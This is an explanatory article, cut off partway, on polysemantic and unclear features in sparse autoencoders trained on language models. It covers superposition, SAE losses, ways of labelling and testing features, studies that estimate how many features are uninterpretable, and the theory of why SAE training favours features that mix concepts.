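# Polysemantic and uninterpretable features in sparse autoencoders

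## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and how often one is unclear

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internals. An SAE represents each snapshot of the larger network's activity with a few active units from a very large set. Researchers call these units features and hope that each one stands for a single concept, meaning a property of the input such as "describes a species" or "is in Arabic script", but many features do not.

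Suppose a researcher reads the passages that activate one feature most strongly. Some describe beetle species, with details of their wing cases, antennae and habitat. Others recount the sieges and generals of old wars. No ordinary concept covers both groups. A researcher who took this for a species feature and used it to find text about species would also keep finding military history.

That feature is invented, but a published feature corresponds to half of it. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists a feature from the small language model GPT-2 labelled "scientific classification terms related to different species". A second labelling model gave it almost the same description.

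### Activations and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. In Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, this list has 3,584 entries.

When the entries of such a vector are the outputs of single neurons, they are often hard to interpret one at a time, because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

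The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than its activation vector has dimensions. A space of 3,584 dimensions can hold only 3,584 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) states the hypothesis that each concept gets its own direction and that these directions interfere slightly with each other. The interference does little damage as long as few concepts are present at once, which is true of most text. Each direction spreads over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many directions, so a single neuron responds to a mix of concepts.

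Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to several things. They explain this with a toy model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token.

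- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The second arrangement has the lower loss, so training that minimises this loss favours the neuron that mixes A and B.

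### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If concepts are directions, then the natural thing to do is to look for the directions and ignore the neurons. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder computes how active each feature is on a given activation vector $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and a learned bias for feature $i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

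$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The number of features $m$ is called the dictionary size, or width, and is normally much larger than the number of entries in $x$.

Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise a loss. In the version that Templeton and colleagues use, it is the average over many activation vectors of

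$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any one token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the SAE could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, getting the same reconstruction with almost no penalty. The SAE's L0 is the average number of features active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

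A case small enough to do by hand has a three-number activation vector, $x = (1.0, 2.0, 0.7)$, and four features with decoder directions of length 1:

| Feature | Decoder direction | Direction · $x$ | After a bias of −0.2 and ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.4 | 0 |
| D | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.64 | 0 |

(For simplicity the encoder weights equal the decoder directions and the decoder bias is zero. In a real SAE training sets them separately.)

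Two features are active, so this token contributes 2 to the average that makes up L0. The reconstruction is

$$2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5 \times (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5)$$

This misses $x$ by $(-0.2, 0.4, 0.2)$, a reconstruction error of 0.24. With $\lambda = 0.4$ the penalty is $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1.0$, and the total loss is 1.24. Dropping the biases would raise A to 2.2 and B to 0.7. The reconstruction error would fall to 0.16, but the penalty would rise to 1.16 and the total to 1.32. So the SAE gets a lower loss with a slightly less accurate reconstruction.

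Neither term of the loss involves concepts. If feature A were the beetles-and-wars feature, its activation of 2.0 would enter the sum in the same way whether the model had just read about a beetle or a siege.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. The following year, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token. In the largest, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

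### How researchers read a feature

Training does not label the features. To find out what a feature does, a researcher runs the language model over a large body of text, records how strongly the feature fires on each token, and collects activating passages, which are short stretches of text with the active tokens highlighted. Often these are only the passages where the feature fires most strongly.

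Some features have a clear pattern. For example, the passages that most strongly activate one Claude 3 Sonnet feature are almost all about the Golden Gate Bridge. Passages that activate it more weakly include ones about similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that activation strength reflects the model's confidence that the concept is present, and that the SAE has separated neighbouring concepts imperfectly.

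People can't read passages for millions of features, so a language model does the first reading. It gets a set of passages that activate a feature and writes an automatic label, a short description of what they share. The strongest-activating passages alone may not show what the feature does the rest of the time. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking these labels by hand, therefore used 20 passages per feature, five from each quarter of the activation range.

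A second step tests the label. In the version called detection, a language model is given the label and a mixture of passages, some that activate the feature and some random ones that don't, and has to predict which ones activate it. The detection score is the fraction it gets right, and guessing would score about 0.5. For example, suppose the illustrative feature is labeled "descriptions of species" and the test uses five beetle passages and five war passages that activate it, plus ten passages that don't. A model that applied the label perfectly would accept the beetle passages, wrongly reject the war passages and correctly reject the other ten. It would get 15 of 20 right, or 0.75, which is well above chance even though the label misses half of what the feature does.

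*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats a test of this kind as evidence, not proof, about whether a feature tracks one concept. The result depends on the sampled text, both language models, and how broad a single concept can be. For example, "monuments" can count as one concept or as a long list of them, depending on the level of detail.

### How common unclear features are

The first careful ratings were encouraging. In the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, one author scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The study divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled across all of them, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one reads only the passages that activate them most. The rater gave each interval up to 14 points, based on confidence in an interpretation, how well the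 active tokens and the unit's effect on the model's output fitted it, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

This is good evidence that SAE features are clearer than neurons, at least in that model, but it is a weak estimate of how many features are clear in a modern SAE. The study used one rater and a one-layer model, and it left out 460 of the 4,096 features, 168 because they were dead and 292 because they fired on fewer than one in a million examples. Bricken and colleagues did not think the remaining features were completely monosemantic, and suspected some undetected mixing at low activations.

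A more recent count looks much worse. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) wanted to use Neuronpedia's labels to train a model that describes features, and first checked the quality of the labels by hand. They drew 200 features at random from one SAE in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. The SAE has about 262,000 features and takes its input from layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter model.

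| Result of the hand check | Features | Share of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top passages too varied to show a coherent pattern | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate published label | 23 | 11.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate published label | 22 | 11% |

About one feature in nine had both a readable pattern and a label that described it. Among the features with a readable pattern, the label was right about half the time.

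The sample of 200 random features is large enough for this one SAE, and puts the true share of features with varied top passages between about 71% and 83% at 95% confidence. It doesn't directly measure the rate for other layers, dictionary sizes or training methods, and the rate is probably uneven even within this SAE. Gemma Scope 2 uses a training objective that gives priority to features early in the list, and Meng and colleagues noticed that clear, well-labelled features were more common there. A uniform draw from 262,000 features lands mostly on the later ones. The share also counts every feature equally, regardless of how much it activates. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang measured, the ten features that fired most often made up a median of 7.8% of all activation on an input.

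The count of coherent features could be too low or too high. Readers can miss a pattern, and Bricken and colleagues report features that made no sense at first but became clear on closer inspection. However, Meng and colleagues read only the top passages, where mixing is hardest to see, so some of the 45 coherent features may be less coherent than they looked.

Kim and colleagues give a second estimate, from an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Three researchers experienced in interpretability each used a classifier to help sort all the features. In their results, the automatic labels explained 45% to 51% of the features well, and about 43% to 46% were noisy, meaning that the passages had no coherent pattern. Most of the rest had a pattern that the labels didn't describe.

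These totals are less reliable than they look. Each researcher chose the final category by hand for only 85 to 106 features, and the classifier labelled nearly all the others. On 233 features for which one of the study's authors and a language model had prepared reference answers, the hand labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the categories, where 1 is perfect. The classifier's labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29, although the reference set over-represents hard cases. When labelling by hand, the researchers also called only 18% to 24% of features noisy (16 of 88, 20 of 85 and 25 of 106). The system had picked those features for being typical or ambiguous, so they are not a random sample either, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the 43% to 46%.

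The two counts come from different models and from dictionaries of very different sizes, and the groups chose their passages differently, so we can't tell from this comparison why they differ so much.

Neuronpedia has no activating passages for some published features, so a reader who wanted to check a label would first have to run the SAE and collect them. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose training data, looked up the four Gemma Scope 2 features that mattered most to its method. Three had no activating passages on Neuronpedia, and one of those three also had no label. The fourth, "numbers after quotes", had both a label and passages.

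Neither hand count separates features that mix a few concepts from features that match no concept. The beetles-and-wars feature would be counted among the 155 in Meng and colleagues' sample, along with features whose passages share nothing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own scheme and suggest that polysemantic features may need a separate category from noisy ones.

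## Mixed, noisy or misread: telling unclear features apart

When a reader can't say what a feature does, the problem may be the feature itself, its label, or how the reader examined it. A better label solves only some of these problems, so it's worth identifying the cause.

There are four cases, and all depend on whether some description predicts the feature. A description predicts a feature if passages that fit the description activate the feature far more often than random passages do, and most passages that activate the feature fit the description. Both conditions must hold on passages that nobody used to write the description.

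- A mixed (polysemantic) feature has no single concept that predicts it. A short list of two or more unrelated concepts does, and each concept on the list activates the feature by itself.
- A noisy feature has no concept, and no short list of concepts, that predicts it.
- A feature with a missed concept has one concept that predicts it, but the reader hasn't found it. Until someone does, the passages look mixed or noisy.
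- A clear feature with a wrong label has one concept that readers can find easily, but the published label names something else, or something much too broad or too narrow.

"Noisy" is always a provisional label, because it means that people looked for a concept and didn't find one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description. By that definition, some features that look noisy could track information that the model uses but people have no word for. Showing this for a given feature would require describing the concept well enough to test it.

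Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) give real examples in *FADE*, a set of tests for how well a label fits a feature. One is a clear feature with a wrong label. It fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label matched the feature fairly well on natural text, but passages that a language model wrote from the label didn't activate the feature strongly. Another feature was mixed, because its label captured its main concept but unrelated passages also activated it strongly. A third responded to the word "each" and also to many general, unrelated words. It falls somewhere between mixed and noisy, because it has one reliable concept and a remainder that nobody could name.

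Labels account for a measurable part of the problem. Puri and colleagues define a purity score, which is close to 1 when a feature's strong activations come only from passages that fit its label. For an SAE with about 16,000 features, Neuronpedia's labels had an average purity of 0.60, and new labels by Puri and colleagues had 0.69. The SAE was the same, so at least some of the apparent impurity came from the labels. (They had used the same tests to improve their labelling prompt, which probably flatters the new labels a little.)

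A feature can also be dense, unstable or dead, but none of these properties is enough to tell which of the four cases applies. A dense feature fires on a large share of tokens, commonly more than 10%. An unstable feature rarely reappears when someone retrains the SAE with a different random seed.

Density is how often a feature fires. A feature for "this text is in English" could fire almost constantly and still be clear, while the beetles-and-wars feature could be both rare and mixed. Stability is whether a second training run finds the same feature, which one can't learn by reading passages from the first. A dead feature has no activating passages, so there is nothing to classify.

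### Grouping the passages and testing the groups

The beetles-and-wars feature shows how to tell the cases apart. All the numbers given for it here are invented.

A researcher collects 200 passages that activate a feature, 50 from each quarter of its activation range, and sorts them by subject. Of the 50 strongest, 41 describe species and 7 describe wars. Of the 50 weakest, 10 describe species and 26 describe wars. Of all 200, 96 describe species, 80 describe wars and 24 describe neither. Someone who had read only the strongest quarter would have called this a species feature with a few odd passages.

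(These totals don't show how often the feature fires on each subject in ordinary text. Weak activations are normally much more common than strong ones, and this sample gives them equal weight.)

How a feature looks also depends on the text used to test it. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied one neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. On one dataset, the neuron seemed to respond to song titles. On each of two other datasets, it seemed to respond to a different concept. They therefore recommend running such experiments on several datasets. The same thing could easily happen with an SAE feature. On a collection of biology papers, the beetles-and-wars feature would seem to respond only to beetles.

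Groups in a sample of 200 don't prove much by themselves, because people can find themes in almost any pile of text. So the researcher tests each group's description on new passages, in both directions:

1. She collects 100 new passages about species, 100 about wars and 100 random ones, without checking the feature first. Of these, 88, 79 and 1 activate it.
2. She draws 100 new passages that activate the feature, again from across the activation range. Of these, 47 are about species, 40 are about wars and 13 are about neither.

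"Species" covers fewer than half of the activating passages, while "species or wars" covers 87 of them, and passages about either topic alone activate the feature. The new species passages also activated the feature more often than the random ones did, which rules out the possibility that the groups were just noise in the sample.

The second direction requires passages chosen because they activate the feature. Zhang and Wang illustrate this with a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set would probably contain neither. A label that named only Socrates would then get a perfect score, because it would correctly predict that the feature never activates.

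### Looking for one shared concept

The feature might also be responding to something that passages about species and passages about wars have in common. Both often come from encyclopedias and tend to contain dates and unusual names. If the feature represents encyclopedic style, then it is clear and the researcher has misread it.

Minimal pairs can separate these possibilities. These are pairs of passages that differ in only one respect, so that a change in activation has only one likely cause. The researcher writes 40 passages of each type below:

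| Passage | If mixed | If the concept is encyclopedic style | Invented result, out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Species description with dates and Latin names | Fires | Fires | 35 |
| The same without dates or Latin names | Fires | Fires | 31 |
| The same facts in a chatty letter | Fires | Silent | 29 |
| War account with dates | Fires | Fires | 32 |
| The same without dates | Fires | Fires | 30 |
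| The same events in a chatty letter | Fires | Silent | 27 |
| Encyclopedia entry on a bridge or a chemical | Silent | Fires | 2 |
| Recipe with dates added | Silent | Silent | 1 |
| Recipe with Latin names added | Silent | Silent | 4 |

The letters and the encyclopedia entries are the most informative examples here. Species and wars activate the feature in any style, but the encyclopedic style doesn't activate it on other subjects. Dates and Latin names are neither necessary nor sufficient. So the feature is mixed, at least when judged against these alternatives. Someone could still propose another shared property, which would need to be tested with its own pairs.

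If Latin names alone had activated the feature in most of the recipes, and species descriptions without them had not, the right description for that half of the feature would have been "Latin names" rather than "species".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran tests of this kind on real features. Earlier work had identified "reasoning features" by looking for features that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Ma and colleagues selected 100 such features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. This alone produced a statistically significant rise in activation for 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, although some rises were small.

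They then tested 248 of the remaining features with passages written by a language model. Some passages contained no reasoning but matched the pattern that the feature seemed to detect. Others paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature. None of the features passed. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down", which would make them clear features with the wrong label.

This is good evidence against the label "reasoning" for most of these features, but the last test is very hard to pass. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and could stop once it had three of each kind. A feature that tracked reasoning 95% of the time might well fail it. Measuring how often a description fails requires a fixed set of pairs written in advance, as in the table. Ma and colleagues also say their results don't rule out mixed features, which could combine a verbal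 cue with some aspect of reasoning.

### What the decoder direction and interventions add

The evidence so far has been about when a feature fires, which doesn't always match what its decoder direction does. Zhang and Wang describe two features from an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small research model. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times and overlapped only 7 times. A reader who saw only those passages would have expected the features to have different effects, but adding either decoder direction to the model's activations raised its score for the same next token by a similar amount.

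Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into next-token scores shows which tokens the feature directly promotes. For example, Neuronpedia lists a GPT-2 feature labelled "scientific names of plant or animal species". The tokens it promotes most are "aceae", "coli", "genus" and "idae", which fit the label and don't suggest a second subject. However, the list can't rule out other triggers, and Neuronpedia has no activating passages for this feature that could be checked for them. The method also captures only the feature's direct effect on the output, and a feature in an early layer may affect the output mostly through later layers.

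For the beetles-and-wars feature, tokens like "genus" and "idae" should appear alongside ones like "siege" and "troops". The researcher can then add the decoder direction while the model continues a neutral sentence, such as "The book on the table was about". Suppose that, out of 100 continuations, the number about species rises from 2 to 31 and the number about wars from 3 to 24. The feature has only one decoder direction, so it pushes towards both subjects whichever one activated it. If the feature instead represented encyclopedic style, the continuations should become more formal without favouring either subject.

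If adding a feature has no effect on a model's output, that is only weak evidence that the feature is noise, because its label may still fit the passages that activate it. Puri and colleagues added features and measured how much this could increase the share of continuations that contained the labelled concept, on a scale from 0 (no increase) to 1 (every continuation contained it). With their own labels, features in the 16,000-feature SAE averaged only 0.17. The same labels did well on natural text, averaging 0.78 on a 0-to-1 measure of whether passages containing the concept activated the feature more strongly.

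These are the results that each case predicts:

| Case | Descriptions tested on new passages | Minimal pairs | Adding the decoder direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | Each group's description works, but none covers most activating passages | Each subject activates the feature without any property they share | Promotes all the subjects |
| Noisy | The groups' descriptions do no better than chance | No change has a consistent effect | No consistent change |
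| One concept, missed | Each group's description works in part | One shared property is enough, and removing it stops the activation | Promotes the shared property |
| Clear, wrong label | The published label does badly and a new one does well | The new label's concept matters and the old label's doesn't | Promotes the new label's concept |

In practice, the hardest features to tell apart are noisy ones and ones whose pattern people have missed. Paraphrasing the passages that activate a feature can help a little. If the feature still activates on most of them after rewording, it probably responds to something regular in them that nobody has named.

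### Words with several senses

Words with several senses make a good test of these definitions. Such words are called polysemous, which is easy to confuse with polysemantic. "Bank" is a polysemous word, because it can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. But a feature that fires on both senses of "bank" isn't necessarily polysemantic. It depends on what else activates it:

- If it fires on both senses of "bank" but not on "lender" or "riverside", then its concept is the word "bank". This is a clear feature.
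- If it fires on "lender" and on the financial sense of "bank" only, then its concept is financial institutions. This is also a clear feature.
- If it fires on both senses of "bank", on "lender" and on "riverside", then it is mixed.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs separate word senses in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half, such as "space" for astronauts and "space" between someone's teeth. For each sentence, they found the feature that fired most strongly on the shared word. An SAE gets a pair right if this feature is the same in both sentences when the meanings match, and different when they don't. Guessing would get half of the pairs right.

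A published SAE for GPT-2 got 66% right. Its top feature was the same in 94% of the same-meaning pairs, but also in 62% of the different-meaning pairs. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B got 52% right. Its top feature was the same in 74% of the same-meaning pairs and 70% of the different-meaning pairs, so it gave almost no information about whether the meanings matched.

Larger dictionaries helped up to a point. When Minegishi and colleagues trained their own SAEs on layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy rose from 60% with 6,144 features to 67% with 49,152, then slipped to 66% with 98,304. These SAEs may not be typical. By default, their training text came from the same dataset as the test, and the version with 24,576 features wasn't very sparse, with an L0 of 531 for activation vectors with only 768 entries.

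The evaluation also can't show that a feature is mixed. Suppose the strongest feature tracks the word "space" and a weaker one tracks outer space. Both features are clear, and together they distinguish the senses, but the pair of sentences still counts as an error. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may not be the one that reflects the word's meaning.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) asked how much apparent mixing comes from shared words. They compared sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine language models they tested, sharing a word made the neurons' activity more similar than sharing a meaning did.

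They then looked at SAE features, using 407 words with two clearly different senses. They called a feature sense-blind for a word if it fired on both senses and its average activation differed between them by less than half a standard deviation. For GPT-2, they compared an SAE with about 32,000 features to one with about 128,000:

| GPT-2 layer | Sense-blind share of active features, 32k SAE | Sense-blind share of active features, 128k SAE |
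| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

The larger SAE had a higher share of sense-blind features at four of the five layers, so quadrupling the number of features didn't make them respond more selectively to word senses. This fits the levelling-off that Minegishi and colleagues found at layer 4, although they used a different measure.

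The percentages are rough because each sense had only about ten sentences. With so few, the test would label a feature sense-blind about a quarter of the time even if its true difference was 0.8 standard deviations, and it would fail to label a feature with no true difference as sense-blind about as often. The comparison between the two SAEs is more reliable than either column by itself, since both were tested on the same words in the same way.

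Sense-blind features are harder to classify. Ait Hou and Hwa describe them as monosemantic for a word form rather than a concept. If a concept is any property of the input, then "is the word *bank*" is a concept, and a feature that tracks it is clear and just needs an accurate label. But a feature can be sense-blind for "bank" without tracking that word specifically, for example if it fires on every noun.

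Ait Hou and Hwa's main example has this problem. Feature 5132 in the 32k SAE at layer 8 was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "dance". Neuronpedia labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it fired on 47.5% of all inputs, so it is probably also dense. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form. That doesn't follow, because "foot" and "church" have different word forms. The Neuronpedia label is almost certainly wrong, but the feature could be responding to something that most content words share, or it could be noisy. Telling these two possibilities apart would take the kind of tests described above.

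### How broad is one concept?

A feature that fires on both senses of "bank" responds to one concept if concepts are words, and two if they are meanings. A more general objection is that what counts as "one concept" depends on the level of detail the reader chooses. A reader could call the beetles-and-wars feature clear by naming its concept "encyclopedic subjects", or call an ordinary species feature mixed by listing beetles, ferns and frogs as separate concepts. If readers can always relabel features this way, then whether a feature counts as mixed depends on their vocabulary rather than on the feature.

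Once its level of detail is fixed, a description makes predictions that can be wrong. Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, then ask whether a description predicts the feature's behaviour on new inputs better than an uninformative baseline.

"Encyclopedic subjects" does badly on this test. It covers the 87 activating passages about species or wars, but it also implies that the feature will fire on rivers, composers and chemicals. If only 3 of 100 passages on those subjects activate the feature, the label has gained coverage by including a lot of text that doesn't activate it. "Beetles" has the opposite problem, since nearly all beetle passages activate the feature but most activating passages aren't about beetles. Redescribing a feature therefore isn't enough to make it clear or mixed, because the new description has to pass the same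 test.

I think this reply works against the strong version of the objection, but it leaves a weaker one standing.

The test shows whether a description is accurate at a given level, but not which level is right or when two concepts count as unrelated. The label "species or wars" also passes. Puri and colleagues accept a label that lists several unrelated topics, as long as it covers everything the feature responds to. A high score for such a label means people understand the feature, but the feature can still be mixed.

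One test is whether the feature fires on other members of the broader category. If a feature fires on beetles and ferns, and also on frogs, fungi and whales that weren't in the original sample, it makes sense to call its concept "species". The beetles-and-wars feature doesn't fire on rivers, composers or chemicals, which is a good reason to count two concepts.

Some features will stay ambiguous, and careful readers could disagree about them even after seeing the same results. For example, a feature that fires on battles and chess games might represent one concept, such as attack and defence, or two. Two groups could therefore count different numbers of mixed features in the same SAE without either making a mistake, so a count is hard to interpret unless the group also states how finely it divides concepts.

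## Why training rewards features that mix concepts

An SAE's loss is lower when reconstruction is accurate and few features are active. Giving each concept its own feature often achieves both, but sometimes a mixed feature gives a lower loss, and training then moves towards it.

In other cases a clean dictionary and a mixed one have the same loss, so nothing in training favours the clean one. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two concepts always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without extra assumptions. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, built artificial activations from concept directions they had chosen. They found dictionaries with almost no reconstruction error whose features matched none of the concepts.

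### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how one feature absorbs parts of several concepts when the dictionary is too small. The paper calls this hedging, and it happens because mixing the concepts lowers the reconstruction error.

Suppose a model has two perpendicular concept directions of length 1, one for "describes an insect" and one for "describes a beetle". Every description of a beetle also describes an insect. The SAE has only one feature, and it rebuilds each activation vector by projecting it onto that feature's direction. Here are the errors for a pure insect feature and for one with some beetle mixed in:

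| Activation vector | Share of vectors | Error with pure feature (1, 0) | Error with mixed feature (0.96, 0.28) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insect only, (1, 0) | 30% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Insect and beetle, (1, 1) | 10% | 1 | 0.46 |
| Neither, (0, 0) | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The mixed feature reconstructs ordinary insects slightly worse than the pure feature does, but beetles much better, which cuts the average error by 30%. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for the same probabilities and found its minimum at a mixture of the two directions. Adding a sparsity penalty didn't move the minimum, because both features fire on exactly the same vectors and are therefore equally sparse.

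They also trained single-feature SAEs on two perpendicular concepts in a 50-dimensional space. The first concept was present in 25% of the vectors, and they varied how the second depended on it:

- When the concepts were independent, the feature learned only the first one.
- When the second concept occurred only alongside the first, the feature absorbed it about a quarter as strongly as the first. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help.
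- When the second concept was more likely alongside the first but also occurred alone, the feature mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty. A strong penalty prevented this, because a mixed feature also fires on the second concept alone and so is less sparse.
- When the second concept was less likely alongside the first, the feature absorbed a negative amount of it. A stronger penalty didn't help here either.

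With two features instead of one, the SAE recovered both concepts in the last two settings, even under a weak penalty. So in this toy model, hedging occurs only when the concepts are statistically linked and the SAE has too few features. Chanin and colleagues argue that both conditions almost certainly hold for language models, because even very large SAEs seem to miss concepts and nearly every concept correlates with some others.

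### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true concept directions of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If a feature contains part of a concept that has no feature of its own, adding a feature for that concept should remove that part from the original feature.

They took a trained SAE with $L$ features, added 64 new ones and trained it on another 250 million tokens. They also trained the original SAE on the same tokens without the additions. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two resulting decoder directions of feature $i$. The hedging degree is

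$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|\mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\mathrm{new}})\| - \|\mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\mathrm{rand}})\|\Big)$$

The first term is the length of the change's projection onto the space spanned by the new features' decoder directions. The second is the same quantity for 64 random directions, which estimates the overlap expected by chance. The first term uses decoder directions because absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one's role, changes the general feature's encoder but not its decoder direction.

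On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell as the dictionary grew but was still above zero at 65,536 features, the largest size tested. Layer and L0 affected it much less.

The random directions are probably too weak a baseline. Decoder directions change in response to reconstruction errors, which lie mostly in directions where the activations vary a lot. The new features learn directions like these too, so some extra overlap would appear even without hedging. 64 features from a separately trained SAE would be a better control. This problem matters most for the largest SAEs, where the measured effect is small, but the sharp rise in small SAEs is harder to explain without hedging.

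Chanin and colleagues also added one feature to an SAE with 8,192 features, and it fired on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. This is a plausible case of hedging, but the two concepts are so closely related that few readers would have called the original feature mixed. Chanin and colleagues expect hedging in language models to look like a bit of noise in every feature, which is quite different from a feature that fires about equally often on two unrelated subjects.

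*HiPACE* (2026) reports little sign of hedging in an SAE for Pythia-160M, but its test couldn't have detected much hedging. The paper compared the encoder and decoder directions of 50 features and found that they nearly matched, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. Hedging changes both directions in the same way, so a heavily hedged feature would also get a high score.

### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

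Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, develop a more general theory. They borrow two terms from the theory of data compression: the rate, which here is just the L0, and the distortion, which is the average reconstruction error. They then add a measure of how mixed the features are:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(\hat{v}_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

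Here $\hat{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $v_\ell$ is the true direction of concept $\ell$, and $m$ is the dictionary size. For each feature, the formula finds the concept that it matches best and measures how much of the feature's direction is left over. If the concept directions are perpendicular, some values for a single feature are:

- 0 for a feature that matches one concept exactly
- 0.08 for the hedged insect feature, because $1 - 0.96^2 \approx 0.08$
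- 0.5 for an equal blend of two concepts
- 0.67 for an equal blend of three concepts

$P$ does not depend on whether the concepts are related. Equal blends of "insect" with "beetle" and of "beetle" with "siege" both score 0.5. Calculating $P$ also requires knowing the true concept directions, so nobody can do it for a real language model.

Mencattini and colleagues define $R^*(D_0, P_0)$ as the lowest rate that any SAE of a given kind can reach with distortion at most $D_0$ and polysemanticity at most $P_0$. They prove that lowering $P_0$ can never lower this rate, because a stricter limit leaves only a subset of the same SAEs to choose from. For the same reason, a stricter limit can't reduce the lowest distortion achievable at a fixed rate.

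This is true, but it would be equally true of a limit on any other property of an SAE. It doesn't show that requiring clean features raises the training loss in practice, and Mencattini and colleagues say that for some data the loss doesn't rise at all. The interesting part of the theory is when it does.

Experiments show that training can favor features that mix concepts. In one, an SAE with three features started out nearly monosemantic on data with four concepts, and training rotated its features into mixtures as the distortion fell. Another experiment used 20 concepts in a six-dimensional space and added a penalty for mixing to the loss. SAEs with less mixing had a higher rate or a higher distortion.

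### Three concepts and two features

To work out exactly when mixing pays, Mencattini and colleagues make four simplifying assumptions:

1. Concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1.
2. The SAE has no biases.
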